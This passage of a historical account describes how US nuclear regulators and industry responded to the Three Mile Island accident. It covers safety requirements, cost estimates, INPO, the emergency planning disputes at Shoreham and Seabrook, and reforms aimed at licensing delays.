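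The task force disagreed most about hydrogen. The accident had produced more of it than NRC rules required designers to consider. The members recommended filling General Electric's Mark I and Mark II containment buildings with nitrogen so that hydrogen could not burn. Among running plants, only Vermont Yankee and Hatch 2, in Georgia, would have had to change. A minority wanted every reactor to be able to add a recombiner, a device that turns hydrogen back into water, within a few days of an accident. Fewer than a third of the members supported doing this quickly, but the report included their view, and the 1981 rule adopted a version of it.

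At TMI-2, pumps had sent radioactive water out of the containment building before the building sealed. The task force required owners to make containment buildings seal in response to more than one kind of signal. It also found that at some plants, resetting the signal could automatically reopen some of the valves that sealed the building, and it told owners to check for this fault and correct it. Metropolitan Edison had known little about how much the pipes and pumps outside the building leaked, and shielding there was too thin for workers to reach some equipment safely. Owners now had to test for leaks and check that people could still reach vital areas after an accident.

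### People and procedures

The task force said the most important lesson of the accident was that plants needed to be operated more reliably. It put less weight on equipment, although plants had to add many new gauges.

The shift technical advisor needed a degree in engineering or science, or equivalent education, and training in how the plant behaved in accidents. The advisor did not command the crew. Routine duties included studying operating experience, so that another warning like the one from Davis-Besse would not be lost. Each plant needed an advisor on every shift, so its owner had to hire or train several people when every other owner needed them too.

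Supervisors also had to hand over each shift with a signed checklist. During the accident, managers and engineers had filled the control room at TMI-2. Owners now had to keep out everyone who was not needed and provide two other places nearby. Managers and engineers could advise the crew from a technical support center, which held drawings of the plant, and spare operators and technicians could wait for instructions in a separate area.

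The control-room reviews took longest. At TMI-2, the controls and displays were badly arranged, and more than a hundred alarms sounded in the first minutes of the accident. Each owner had to examine the whole control room, correct serious faults and install a computer display of the plant's most important readings. In December 1982, Eisenhut's letter on these reviews, a supplement to NUREG-0737, combined them with the work on accident instruments and emergency procedures so that owners would not design each separately. The letter came more than three and a half years after the accident, and many owners needed several more years to finish.

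Changes to simulators also took years. Before the accident, many crews had trained on a simulator of a different plant, and the one the TMI-2 operators used could not reproduce the conditions they later faced. The NRC added more simulator work to its training and examinations after 1979, but it did not adopt a general rule requiring simulators suited to each plant until 1987.

The NRC had begun stationing resident inspectors at some plants in 1978, and Carter's response to the Kemeny Commission sped this up. Within a few years every running plant had at least one. A resident inspector could walk into the control room unannounced, watch a test and check by hand whether a valve was open, so the NRC relied less on the owner's paperwork. But one or two people could see only a small part of each day's work at a plant, so residents did not provide the detailed inspection that the task force had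 thought too expensive.

### Two plants under the new requirements

Davis-Besse was one of the Babcock & Wilcox reactors that the NRC kept shut in the spring of 1979. It returned to service in July, after its owner made the first changes the NRC had ordered. The longer list of changes followed in stages over the next several years, along with the control-room review.

On 9 June 1985 Davis-Besse lost its main feedwater again. An operator pressed the wrong buttons and cut off both steam generators from backup feedwater, and both backup pumps then shut down automatically. For about 12 minutes the steam generators had no feedwater, while staff ran to restart the pumps by hand. The relief valve also stuck open, but an operator closed the valve behind it. The core was not damaged. The plant stayed shut until December 1986, far longer than in 1979. The new requirements had not made its feedwater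 reliable, but its crew restored cooling in time, which the crew at TMI-2 had failed to do.

TMI-1 had a reactor from the same manufacturer and was in good condition, but its outage lasted more than six years. According to TMIA, Governor Thornburgh told the NRC on 22 June 1979 that he strongly opposed any plan to restart TMI-1 until several serious issues were resolved. TMI-1 and Davis-Besse needed similar equipment changes, so the main differences between them were their owners and locations.

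Sequoyah 1 was waiting for a license when the accident happened, and in February 1980 it became the first plant to receive one afterward. The NRC's *FY-80 Program Area Review* (1980) records a further approval for low-power testing at Sequoyah on 11 July, eight days after a similar one for North Anna 2. The tests gave operators practice in cooling the reactor without its main pumps, which the TMI-2 crew had tried and failed to do. Sequoyah received full-power approval more than six months after its first license.

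Sequoyah had a further problem with hydrogen. Its containment building used large baskets of ice to condense steam, so it could be smaller and weaker than an ordinary one, but this made it more vulnerable to a hydrogen fire. In July 1979 the task force had not decided whether plants should fill buildings of this type with nitrogen, which would have made it hard for workers to enter them. The Tennessee Valley Authority instead installed electric igniters to burn the hydrogen in small amounts before it built up. The NRC therefore set a requirement for Sequoyah based on its design, and did not adopt a general rule for such plants until 1985.

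### What the industry expected to pay

Alarmed by the draft Action Plan, the Atomic Industrial Forum formed a working group to estimate what the plan would cost. Stephen Howell of Consumers Power, a Michigan utility, and Edwin Zebroski of the industry's Nuclear Safety Analysis Center led the group, which met from 12 to 15 February 1980. AIF (1980) reports the estimates, which cover operating plants and those more than 25 percent built.

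| Item | Estimate, apparently in early 1980 dollars |
|---|---|
| Capital cost | $3.5 billion |
| Delayed construction and longer or extra outages | $32 billion |
| Technical work | 13,000 man-years |
| Cost for one reactor | $28 million to $700 million |
| Technical work for one reactor | About 100 man-years |

Plants at an earlier stage would add another $1 billion. The totals left out everything the NRC had already ordered.

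Delay made up about 90 percent of the cost. At 100 man-years per reactor, the estimate covers roughly 130 reactors, so the capital cost averaged about $27 million per reactor, very close to the bottom of the range for one reactor. A plant near the bottom presumably faced little delay, while one near the top might have sat finished but idle as interest on its loans accumulated.

The estimate has serious weaknesses as a forecast. The industry was trying to persuade the NRC to shorten the list, and it priced a draft "with no further reduction" in the number of items. Many items were so vague that the working group had to guess what they meant before pricing them. The NRC then staged the deadlines and postponed much of the plan. The $35.5 billion total was therefore a warning about an early version of the plan and can't be used as a record of what utilities spent.

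But the industry was right about the cost of lost time. US reactors produced about 65 percent of their maximum possible output in 1978 and about 56 percent in 1980, according to federal energy statistics. Both reactors at Three Mile Island were idle in 1980, and other plants had equipment problems unrelated to the accident, so changes required after TMI-2 explain only part of the fall.

The NRC paid too. In June 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote to House appropriators about redirecting that year's budget to the Action Plan.

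The industry objected to only part of the program. In comments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on the draft plan, the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center said it expected many of the tasks to improve both regulation and plant safety, but it wanted significant changes to some of the others. The AIF working group thought the NRC could rank the tasks by importance and allow more time for the least important. Its own ranking put the tasks in three groups, based on their cost and likely effect on risk.

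The group objected most strongly to filtered vents for containment buildings and plans for accidents worse than a plant was designed to handle, two subjects the draft barely described. Either could cost more than everything else on the list. The group blamed the interest in them on a popular belief that the country had narrowly escaped a much greater catastrophe, a belief it said analysis did not support. It may have been right about the risk to the public, but it reached that conclusion before anyone knew how much of the core had melted.

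### Requirements that came from elsewhere

Utilities were also making expensive changes in these years for reasons that predated the accident. The NRC's review for fiscal 1980 shows that it managed fire protection as a separate program. That work stemmed from a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks started the fire, which disabled much of the safety equipment for one reactor. The NRC adopted a detailed fire rule in November 1980, within weeks of NUREG-0737.

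Earthquake requirements arose separately from the accident. On 13 March 1979, fifteen days before it, the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down because engineers had found an error in the computer program used to calculate earthquake loads on their pipes. Owners across the country then had to inspect pipe supports and compare what contractors had built with the drawings.

A third program concerned equipment qualification, which means proving that cables, motors and instruments will still work in the heat, steam and radiation of an accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists had petitioned the NRC about this in 1977. In May 1980 the agency set a deadline for operating plants, and in 1983 it adopted a general rule. The accident did contribute to this program, because instruments inside the containment building at TMI-2 had failed when the crew needed them.

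Because these programs overlapped, it is easy to attribute too much of the work to the accident. A plant that spent heavily on changes between 1979 and 1983 was usually paying for all the programs, often during the same outage, and its owner had little reason to track the costs separately. Some of the work would have happened without TMI-2, although a less worried NRC might have allowed more time for it.

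### The industry's own inspectors

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta in December 1979, and every US company with a nuclear plant joined. Its first head was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral and the first captain of the nuclear submarine *Nautilus*. Utilities had learned that an accident at one badly run plant could threaten all of them, so each had a reason to care how the others ran their reactors.

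INPO sends a team to each plant every year or two. The team includes experienced staff from other utilities and spends about two weeks watching crews, maintenance and training. It reports to the company's chief executive and grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO keeps the grades confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own jointly, requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums. A bad grade therefore costs a company some money, though the embarrassment probably matters more to its chief executive.

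INPO has more freedom than the NRC to examine how well a plant is managed, because the NRC must tie its demands to a license or a regulation. But INPO cannot close a plant. It criticized the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, for years with little result. The NRC ordered the plant to shut in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then gave the owner's directors a very harsh assessment, and the company's top executives left in early 1988. Pressure from other utilities worked much better once the NRC had stopped the plant from earning money.

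The NRC also depends on INPO. In the 1980s, it accepted INPO's program for accrediting operator training instead of building a full one itself. This saved effort, but the public now relied for part of its protection on inspection reports and grades it could not see.

### Whether the plants became safer

No US commercial reactor has melted its fuel since 1979, but this is limited evidence that the changes made after the accident improved safety. Such accidents were already rare, so a few decades could have passed without one even if nothing had improved.

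Unplanned shutdowns are a more useful measure because they happen often enough to count. By industry figures, a typical US reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in 1980 and fewer than two times a year by the early 1990s. Each shutdown puts some demand on the cooling and feedwater systems, so fewer shutdowns mean fewer chances for a fault like the one at TMI-2 to develop. Output stayed low through the mid-1980s, then rose to almost 90 percent of the maximum by 2000 as utilities learned to run their plants better.

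It is harder to tell how much of this improvement came from the NRC's list. INPO was pressing for fewer shutdowns at the same time, crews were gaining experience, and owners had strong financial reasons to keep expensive reactors running. Most of the improvement came years after the first deadlines, which suggests that better management and maintenance may have mattered more than any single new gauge. In the early 2000s the NRC let owners remove their special sampling systems and dropped the requirement for hydrogen recombiners, because neither did much to reduce the risk from a severe accident. The valve indicators, subcooling meters and accident training have lasted much better.

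The industry had argued from the start that too many small requirements could make plants less safe. The AIF working group pointed out that a task might look useful by itself but add almost nothing once a plant had done several others with the same purpose. If the NRC still demanded it on a short deadline, the same few engineers would have to leave more important work, and a vague requirement might force them to do the job twice. The group wanted to save money, but its argument was reasonable because nobody could quickly train enough nuclear engineers to supply another 13,000 man-years of work.

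In 1981 senior NRC managers interviewed utilities that were running or building plants, and Stello (1981) circulated the results in *Survey by Senior NRC Management to Obtain Viewpoints on the Safety Impact*. Utilities complained that the NRC's demands were straining their staff and disrupting their planning. The managers concluded that the pace and nature of the NRC's actions had "created a potential safety problem" that needed further study. The utilities had an interest in fewer rules, and the survey did not measure accidents or errors, but the managers were criticizing their own agency's actions.

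According to *Improvement in the NRC regulatory programs*, the agency changed parts of its organization and practice as a result, then began a similar survey in autumn 1989. In *NRC Senior Management Survey of the Impact of NRC Activities*, Taylor told the commissioners that the industry again doubted whether NRC activities were having the intended effect on safety. He thought the concern was more pressing because INPO, insurers and states were now inspecting plants too.

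Senior managers visited 13 utilities for the NRC survey *Industry perceptions of the impact of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. A main complaint was that utilities gave in to requests from NRC staff because they feared poor ratings in the agency's regular performance assessments. An inspector's suggestion could therefore use up a plant's time and money without the vote, order or rule that a formal requirement needed.

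## How emergency planning rules let states and counties delay finished plants

Utilities could make most of the changes that followed the accident with their own staff and money. For emergency planning, however, a utility had to show that people could leave the area safely. It did not control the police, schools, hospitals and roads around its plant, so it needed help from state and local governments that might oppose the plant.

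GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1986), a review by Congress's audit office, describes how emergency planning usually worked after the accident. The utility wrote a plan for its own site, and state and local governments wrote plans for the surrounding area. FEMA reviewed the government plans, and the NRC considered FEMA's conclusions when it decided on the license. A related GAO report found that the NRC had not made off-site plans part of licensing before Three Mile Island.

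### What the 1980 rule required

The NRC published its new emergency planning rule on 19 August 1980, and it took effect on 3 November. From then on, the agency could grant an operating license only if it found "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency. It would judge emergency plans against sixteen standards on subjects such as staffing, communications, medical care and training.

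Each plant now had two emergency planning zones. In the inner zone, which extended about 10 miles from the plant, officials had to plan to protect people from a radioactive plume, mainly by evacuating them or keeping them indoors. In the outer zone, which extended about 50 miles, they had to plan to keep contaminated food and water from reaching the public. The Kemeny Commission had advised against a single plan based on fixed distances, and the NRC let officials adjust the boundaries for roads, terrain and population. The inner zone still reached twice as far as the area that the counties around Three Mile Island had planned to evacuate.

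State and local officials also had to be able to alert everyone in the inner zone within about 15 minutes of hearing from the plant, which usually meant installing sirens. In its notice of the rule, the NRC conceded that the technical basis for this figure was open to dispute and that there might never be an accident that required it. The agency chose it because alerting people street by street could take several hours. Every plant also had to hold an exercise with local governments each year, and the state had to take part at each site at least once every three years.

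Running plants had until 1 April 1981 to put their plans into effect. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later found a plan inadequate, the owner had four months to correct it before the agency had to decide whether to close the plant. The NRC had considered and rejected automatic shutdown for plants without approved state and local plans. A running reactor could therefore stay open while officials argued about its plan, but a new one had to wait. In July 1982 the NRC eased the rule for low-power licenses, which now required a finding only about on-site preparedness. Off-site plans still had to be adequate before a plant could run at full power.

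### A condition the utility could not meet alone

Some commenters told the NRC that its draft rule gave state and local governments a veto over nuclear plants. The commissioners acknowledged that government inaction might restrict some reactors, but they thought this was much like the power that states and towns already had through zoning, land-use laws and control of electricity rates. They did recognize that governments usually made those other decisions once, when a utility chose a site, while emergency plans needed their continuing support. Under the new rule, a county could cooperate for years and then refuse when the plant was nearly complete, whereas a town's refusal to rezone land would stop a project before construction.

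Congress had tried to deal with this problem a few weeks earlier. The law authorizing the NRC's budget, enacted on 30 June 1980, let the agency license a plant without an acceptable government plan if a "State, local, or utility plan" gave reasonable assurance of safety. Congressional negotiators did not want to penalize a utility for a state or county's failure to submit a plan. But the NRC's rule did not mention plans written by a utility alone. It allowed only a general exception for insignificant defects, adequate temporary substitutes or "other compelling reasons". The commissioners expected state and local officials to act as partners.

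Most state and county governments did make emergency plans. GAO (1984) reported that governments had developed and tested plans for all 54 sites with operating plants. The exception in the rule mattered only when a government refused to plan, and the main test of it was in Suffolk County, New York.

### Shoreham

Shoreham was an 809-megawatt reactor on the north shore of Long Island. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), its owner, received a construction permit in 1973. Suffolk County began preparing its own emergency plan for the plant in March 1982, but the county legislature stopped the work in February 1983. It resolved that no local plan could protect residents in a serious accident, and that adopting one would mislead them into thinking they were safe. LILCO complained that the county had abandoned a 12-year record of cooperation "virtually overnight". The county then asked the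 NRC to end the licensing case, arguing that the necessary preparedness "does not and will not exist". Mario Cuomo, the state's new governor, declined to impose a plan on the county.

LILCO wrote a substitute plan in which its own employees would warn the public, direct traffic and help evacuees. Suffolk County and the State of New York replied that a private company could not legally do many of these things. LILCO argued that federal law overrode any state law that barred them, that NRC rules did not strictly require the disputed actions, and that the state and county would help in a real accident whatever they said beforehand.

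In February 1985 a New York court ruled that LILCO had no authority to carry out its emergency plan. The NRC's licensing board reached the same conclusion that April, although it decided many of the other planning disputes in LILCO's favor. According to a later NRC summary, the board found that an evacuation would take longer without traffic control. The board would not speculate about what the state and county governments might do once the plant was running. An appeal board agreed later that year.

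In December 1984, LILCO received permission to load fuel, and in July 1985 it received permission to test the reactor at up to 5 percent of full power. The tests made parts of the reactor radioactive, so the plant became more expensive to abandon.

LILCO still had to demonstrate its plan in an exercise. Suffolk County made it a crime to take part in an exercise that simulated the roles of county officials if the county legislature had disapproved it. A federal judge struck down the law on 10 February 1986 (Environmental Law Reporter, 1986), and LILCO held the exercise three days later. FEMA evaluated the exercise but gave no overall verdict on the plan, because it believed it could not give one unless the governments took part or LILCO gained the legal authority it lacked.

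In July 1986, the NRC's commissioners ruled that the boards had been too strict. They accepted LILCO's argument that state and county officials would make their "best effort" in a real accident and would turn to the company's plan because it was "clearly superior to no plan at all". This became known as the realism doctrine. The commissioners did not approve the plan itself, so they sent the case back for more hearings.

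LILCO could not force the county to help, either. In March 1987 a federal appeals court held that Suffolk County had acted lawfully (Environmental Law Reporter, *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, Inc. v. County of Suffolk*, 1987). The county's refusal did not prevent LILCO from applying for a license, so it did not conflict with federal law. The NRC still had to decide whether the county's cooperation was necessary.

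### Seabrook

The Seabrook plant, the site of the mass arrests in 1977, was in New Hampshire, and that state's governor supported it. But six Massachusetts communities were within its 10-mile zone, and in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, Governor Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts refused to submit evacuation plans for them. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) quotes him as saying that "emergency planning and evacuation cannot adequately protect" against the dangers of a serious accident. As many as 70,000 people could be on the nearby beaches in summer, and the roads out were narrow.

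Construction was essentially complete by then, and in October the NRC allowed the owners to load fuel. The main owner, Public Service Company of New Hampshire, was already in financial trouble. A 1979 state law prevented it from charging customers for the plant until the plant produced electricity. The Los Angeles Times article *Seabrook Costs Force N.H. Utility to Default on Bonds* reported that in October 1987 the company said it would miss more than $37.5 million in debt payments. It filed for bankruptcy protection in January 1988, after New Hampshire's highest court ruled that the law also blocked the emergency rate increase the company wanted.

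The refusal delayed the plant but did not cause most of its financial trouble. Bupp's *Seabrook* (1985) called the project an "unqualified financial disaster" more than a year before Dukakis refused to plan. Bupp blamed mismanagement by both the company and its regulators, including a costly dispute over the cooling system in the mid-1970s. The Christian Science Monitor's *Seabrook Clears Another Hurdle to Start-up* puts the original budget at $900 million for two reactors and the final cost at $6.3 billion for one. It attributes the increase to regulatory changes after Three Mile Island, public opposition and trouble raising money.

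Shoreham would have been late even with the county's help, because one of its emergency diesel generators broke down in a 1983 test. New York's utility regulators later found that LILCO had spent about $1.4 billion of the plant's cost imprudently.

### The 1987 rule

In March 1987 the NRC proposed a rule for cases in which governments refused to plan for emergencies. State officials told The Harvard Crimson that Dukakis's and Cuomo's positions had prompted it. The agency received about 11,500 individual letters, 27,000 form letters forwarded from Congress and the White House, and petitions with 16,300 signatures. Dukakis accused the NRC of taking away governors' power to protect their residents, and Illinois, which already had several reactors, also objected. In August the House voted 261 to 160 against an amendment that would have prevented the NRC from applying the rule to two specific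 plants.

The NRC adopted the final version on 29 October. A utility could now rely on its own plan if it met three conditions:

- the governments' refusal was wholly or largely the reason it could not meet the usual standards;
- it had made a sustained, good-faith effort to win their cooperation;
- its plan gave reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures could and would be taken.

The NRC would judge such a plan by the same sixteen standards but make allowance for steps that required government participation. It would assume that state and local officials would do their best to protect people in a real accident. A licensing board could also presume that these officials would generally follow the utility's plan. A government could rebut this second presumption, for example by offering a workable plan that it would use instead.

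That example left opponents in a difficult position. Massachusetts could either give the NRC the workable plan it had been withholding or offer none, in which case the board could presume that state officials would follow the utility's plan. A government could try to rebut the presumption in other ways, but the NRC told its boards not to hesitate to reject any claim that officials would refuse to act in an actual emergency.

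The assumption about officials' intentions was reasonable, since police and firefighters would almost certainly respond to a nuclear accident even if their county had opposed the plant. It was much less certain that they could carry out an unfamiliar plan. Officials who had never practiced it might not know which roads to close or which schools needed buses, and the exercises were supposed to reveal such problems. The NRC acknowledged that a utility's plan would probably protect people less well than one with full government support. FEMA was reluctant to evaluate such plans because it would have to rely so much on conjecture.

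Massachusetts, New York and several groups challenged the rule in court and lost in September 1988. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Massachusetts v. United States* (1989), none of the challengers seriously disputed that officials would try to help. They mainly objected to the presumption that officials would follow the utility's plan, but the court found that presumption reasonable. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the NRC was also assuming that local governments had the resources to carry out the plan, but the judges did not think the rule assumed this. They held only that the NRC could use the presumptions, and opponents could still argue that a particular plan would fail.

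### The 1988 executive order

President Reagan went further on 18 November 1988, ten days after Vice President Bush defeated Dukakis in the presidential election. Executive Order 12657 directed FEMA to help a utility whenever state or local governments failed to plan adequately (Reagan Library 1988). FEMA was to use the utility's resources first and federal resources only as a last resort. It would arrange for warnings, shelters, evacuation and care in federal hospitals where the governments had not, and it would take command in an emergency if no competent state or local authority was available. It was also to seek full repayment.

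The order filled part of the gap in the 1987 rule by offering resources as well as a prediction of how officials would behave. But FEMA had no local police force, and it was unclear whether the agency could lawfully take command. In early 1989 Representative Markey, a longtime opponent of Seabrook, had the Congressional Research Service analyze that legal question. The order probably had little effect on Shoreham, where a licensing board had already relied on the realism doctrine in September 1988 to approve a full-power license.

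### How the two cases ended

That approval lasted a few weeks. The board had dismissed the state and county from the case, but in October an appeal board ruled that the first board had lacked the authority to remove them from a related proceeding. The Los Angeles Times article *New York Nuclear Plant Gets New Setback in License Quest* reports that the appeal board therefore canceled the license authorization and also found some planning issues still unresolved.

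LILCO had meanwhile been negotiating with Cuomo. In May 1988 it agreed to give up Shoreham, but the state legislature did not approve the deal. LILCO and Cuomo reached a second agreement at the end of February 1989. A state agency would buy the plant for one dollar and close it, and LILCO would receive a series of rate increases to recover much of its investment.

The NRC voted 4 to 0 on 20 April 1989 to grant Shoreham its full-power license. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*, it was the first US plant to qualify with an emergency plan written by a utility. LILCO had already agreed not to run the plant at full power until its shareholders voted on the sale, which they approved that June. The local school district, which relied heavily on the plant's taxes, asked the NRC to stop the company from removing the fuel and reducing the staff. The request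 failed, and the state agency took over the license in 1992 and dismantled the reactor. Shoreham had cost about $5.5 billion and never ran commercially.

The dispute at Seabrook delayed even low-power tests. In September 1988 the NRC's executive director recommended a rule on what a plant needed before those tests. *Final Rule on Emergency Planning and Preparedness Requirements for Nuclear Power Plant* (Stello, 1988) traced the need for the rule to an appeal board decision on whether Seabrook first had to have a working public warning system. The company had lost the use of sirens in some of the Massachusetts towns. The rule change removed that obstacle, and the NRC issued a low-power license in May 1989.

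In November 1989 a licensing board approved the company's plan for the Massachusetts communities. The NRC issued the full-power license in March 1990, and the plant started commercial operation that summer. RE Magazine's *A Nightmare Named Seabrook* reports a final cost of $6.6 billion and three bankruptcies among the plant's original owners.

| | Shoreham | Seabrook 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Government that refused | Suffolk County, supported by New York State | Massachusetts |
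| Refusal | February 1983 | September 1986 |
| Construction complete | 1984 | 1986 |
| License for tests at up to 5 percent of power | July 1985 | May 1989 |
| Full-power license | April 1989 | March 1990 |
| Approximate cost | $5.5 billion | $6.3 billion to $6.6 billion |
| Result | Closed without commercial operation | Entered commercial operation in 1990 |

Suffolk County and Massachusetts both failed to prevent a full-power license, but only Shoreham closed. One likely reason is that New York had more influence over the owner. The state regulated LILCO's electricity rates, so it could offer the company a way to recover its money without running the reactor. Massachusetts could not make a similar offer to a New Hampshire utility. Bankruptcy also protected Seabrook's main owner from its creditors while the licensing case continued.

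### Whether the refusals were justified

The county and the governor had real safety concerns. Long Island is narrow, and people living east of Shoreham would have had to drive toward the reactor to leave by road. Suffolk County also argued that many people outside the official zone would leave and block the roads. At Three Mile Island, far more people had left than the official advice covered. At Seabrook, a crowded beach in July would have been harder to evacuate than the same coast in January. An official who believed a plan would fail had good reason not to certify it.

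But the refusals did not make anyone safer if the plants ran anyway. The rule required reasonable protection under local conditions and set no fixed evacuation time, and a plan could combine evacuation with advice to stay indoors. The NRC told Congress that evacuation was difficult at many other sites too, and that governments and utilities there had developed plans it could approve. A county that doubted a plan could have argued for more buses, better roads or limits on the plant's operation in summer. When it refused to plan at all, its safety objection worked as a veto over a technology that Congress had assigned federal regulators to oversee.

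The timing strengthens this criticism, because Long Island's shape and Seabrook's beaches had not changed since the NRC and its predecessor allowed construction to begin. But the agency shared the blame because it had not required detailed evacuation plans before a utility spent the money to build a plant. Officials also had reasons other than evacuation to oppose the plants. Many Long Island residents feared large increases in their electricity bills, for example, so it is hard to separate concern about safety from opposition to the project as a whole.

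### How opposition became delay

The opposition to both plants was older than the emergency planning rule. The accident and the rule gave it a new way to delay them, in four steps:

1. An accident showed that nobody had prepared properly for a large evacuation.
2. The NRC made adequate preparation a condition of running a new plant at full power.
3. A government whose help seemed necessary opposed the plant and withheld that help.
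4. The utility paid interest on a finished plant that earned nothing, while boards and courts decided whether it could do without the government.

The fourth step explains why a government could gain so much from a case it might eventually lose. Each appeal cost the utility far more than it cost the county, and the utility kept paying even when it won. Shoreham waited almost four years for a full-power license after being allowed to run at 5 percent power, and Seabrook waited almost three and a half years after being allowed to load fuel. A refusal before construction would have cost the owners much less. In 1989, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff still considered late withdrawal by governments an unsolved problem and suggested that the agency might need to change its rules again.

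States and counties had much less leverage over a plant that already had a license. When Rockland County withdrew from emergency planning for the Indian Point reactors, north of New York City, the state filled in for the county, and in 1983 the NRC let the reactors keep running. Pilgrim, in Massachusetts, had been shut since April 1986 because of management and safety problems. In December 1988 the NRC unanimously approved its restart, even though Governor Dukakis and other critics cited a FEMA report faulting its evacuation plans, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988).

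Only two plants went through the full sequence. In its 1987 notice, the NRC named Shoreham and Seabrook as the only pending applications for operating licenses in which a government's refusal to plan was an issue. The agency issued full-power licenses to more than 40 reactors between 1981 and 1990. Susquehanna in Pennsylvania, Callaway in Missouri, Wolf Creek in Kansas and Vogtle 1 in Georgia received theirs without a similar dispute, because state and local governments helped prepare the plans. A refusal did not always cause a long delay. In August 1986, Ohio's governor withdrew his support for the emergency plans around the Perry plant, after the governments there had prepared and tested them. The NRC licensed the reactor for full power three months later.

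## Limits on delay and new requirements, 1981 to 2026

By early 1981 the NRC was licensing reactors again, but members of Congress feared that utilities would finish plants faster than the agency could license them. Alan Simpson of Wyoming opened Senate subcommittee hearings on the problem on 25 March. The hearing record, the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Nuclear Powerplant Licensing Delays* (1981), begins with the NRC's estimate that 12 of the 13 plants due for completion in 1981 and 1982 would have to wait for a license afterward, for a combined total of about 90 months.

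### How the NRC counted delay

For each plant, the NRC estimated when construction would end and when it would be ready to issue the operating license, then counted the months between. The average wait was seven and a half months. Three of the 13 plants already had licenses to load fuel or test at low power, but they could not start commercial operation without full-power licenses.

The agency revised its estimates every month. By late March, the estimates had improved for several plants, which Simpson attributed to extra work by the staff, but new delays had appeared at plants due in 1983 and later.

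The estimated delay could also shrink without any extra work if construction fell behind. If a utility expected to finish a plant in January 1982 and the NRC expected to license it in September, the delay was eight months. If completion then slipped to June, the delay fell to three months, although the license would still come in September. Senator Steve Symms of Idaho suspected that later completion dates explained much of the improvement, and that the NRC's dates might not match the utilities' own. He also noted that the agency was counting on changes it had not yet made.

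Events gave Symms some support. The NRC gave Diablo Canyon 1 a low-power license in September 1981, then suspended the license two months later because of the errors in the plant's earthquake design. Counting Diablo Canyon 1 or Zimmer as complete would have meant attributing months of delay to the NRC when neither plant was fit to run.

William Lee, the president of Duke Power, spoke for the industry at the hearing. He accepted that the accident had added to the NRC's workload but also blamed the agency's priorities. Fewer than 200 of its 3,200 employees worked directly on reactor licensing. He wanted to restore the immediate effectiveness rule, which the NRC had suspended in 1979. In the longer term, he wanted Congress to abolish the second hearing and create a single license to build and operate a plant.

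### What an idle plant cost

A utility borrows much of the money for a plant before the plant earns anything. Once the plant runs, customers' payments can cover the interest. If a finished plant has no license, the unpaid interest is added to the debt and accrues interest too. Environmental Law Reporter's *Regulatory Reform Arrives at the NRC* (1981) put interest rates at 15 to 20 percent a year and the cost of delay at up to half a million dollars a day.

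As an example, suppose that a utility owes $1 billion at 15 percent a year, that the lender adds interest monthly, and that the utility pays nothing until the plant starts. The monthly rate is 1.25 percent, so the first month costs $12.5 million, or about $411,000 a day. After seven and a half months, the average wait in the NRC's estimate, the debt has grown by

$1 billion × (1.0125^7.5 − 1) ≈ $98 million.

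The increase would be about $132 million at 20 percent interest and about $64 million at 10 percent. Utilities had borrowed some of the money in earlier years at lower rates, so 15 percent is probably high as an average for a plant's whole debt.

Lee gave a much larger figure, $30 million to $40 million a month for each plant, because he included the cost of replacing the electricity the plant would have produced. For 90 months, the total was $2.7 billion to $3.6 billion. This total depended on the NRC's estimate of delay, which fell whenever construction slipped. Utilities saved no money when that happened, however, because they also owed interest on unfinished plants.

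### Faster hearings and temporary licenses

The NRC moved reviewers back to licensing, and on 12 March it sent Congress a list of further options. The commission, still one member short, agreed on few of them at first.

In late May the NRC let a licensing board's decision in favor of an operating license take effect after a quick review by the commissioners, without waiting for the appeal board. It also stopped boards from considering alternative sites at the operating license stage, since they could settle that question before construction. In June it let boards rule on motions orally. It proposed to limit each party to 50 written questions to any other party, and to make intervenors identify the documents behind each claim at the start.

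Environmental Law Reporter thought the siting change was reasonable but saw a serious problem with the proposal on documents. Intervenors relied heavily on the utility's papers, and they would have to cite evidence before they could demand them. The journal blamed the NRC's staff for most of the delay, yet many of the remedies restricted intervenors. It conceded that the bills then before Congress would probably speed licensing, at least in the short run.

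Those bills would let the NRC temporarily license a finished plant before its hearing ended. The agency had asked for this authority in March 1981 but proposed a limit of 5 percent of full power. Lee objected that a plant could go from low power to full power in a few weeks, while a hearing could last many months. The House bill set no limit on power, while the Senate bill allowed increases in steps of 5 percent, each with its own application and public comments. Critics doubted that a hearing held afterward would matter much, because opponents would find it very hard to persuade a board to order an expensive change once a plant was producing electricity.

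The final version became law on 4 January 1983, as part of the act authorizing the NRC's budget. A temporary license initially limited a plant to 5 percent of full power, and the NRC could then raise the limit in stages. The plant still had to meet the other safety requirements, including an emergency plan. The authority expired at the end of 1983, and the NRC appears never to have used it. By the time Congress acted, faster hearings and construction delays had probably removed most of the need for temporary licenses.

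The same act settled a dispute that had begun at Three Mile Island, where nearby residents had asked for a hearing before the NRC let the owner vent radioactive gas from TMI-2. In November 1980, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *Sholly v. NRC* that the NRC had to hold any requested hearing before it amended a license, even if the change posed no significant hazard. The agency had about 750 applications for such minor amendments. Some of the equipment required after the accident also needed license amendments, so opponents could have used the ruling to delay safety improvements. The 1983 act allowed the NRC to put an amendment into effect before holding the hearing if it found no significant hazard.

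### Limits on backfits

These measures helped owners get licenses but did not stop the NRC from adding requirements. NRC managers had warned in 1981 that the pace of the agency's demands might be creating a safety problem. That autumn the agency set up the Committee to Review Generic Requirements, a group of senior managers led by Victor Stello. Staff who wanted to impose a change on many plants first had to explain to the committee what it would achieve and cost. The committee could only advise the agency's executive director, and it did not review inspectors' requests at individual plants.

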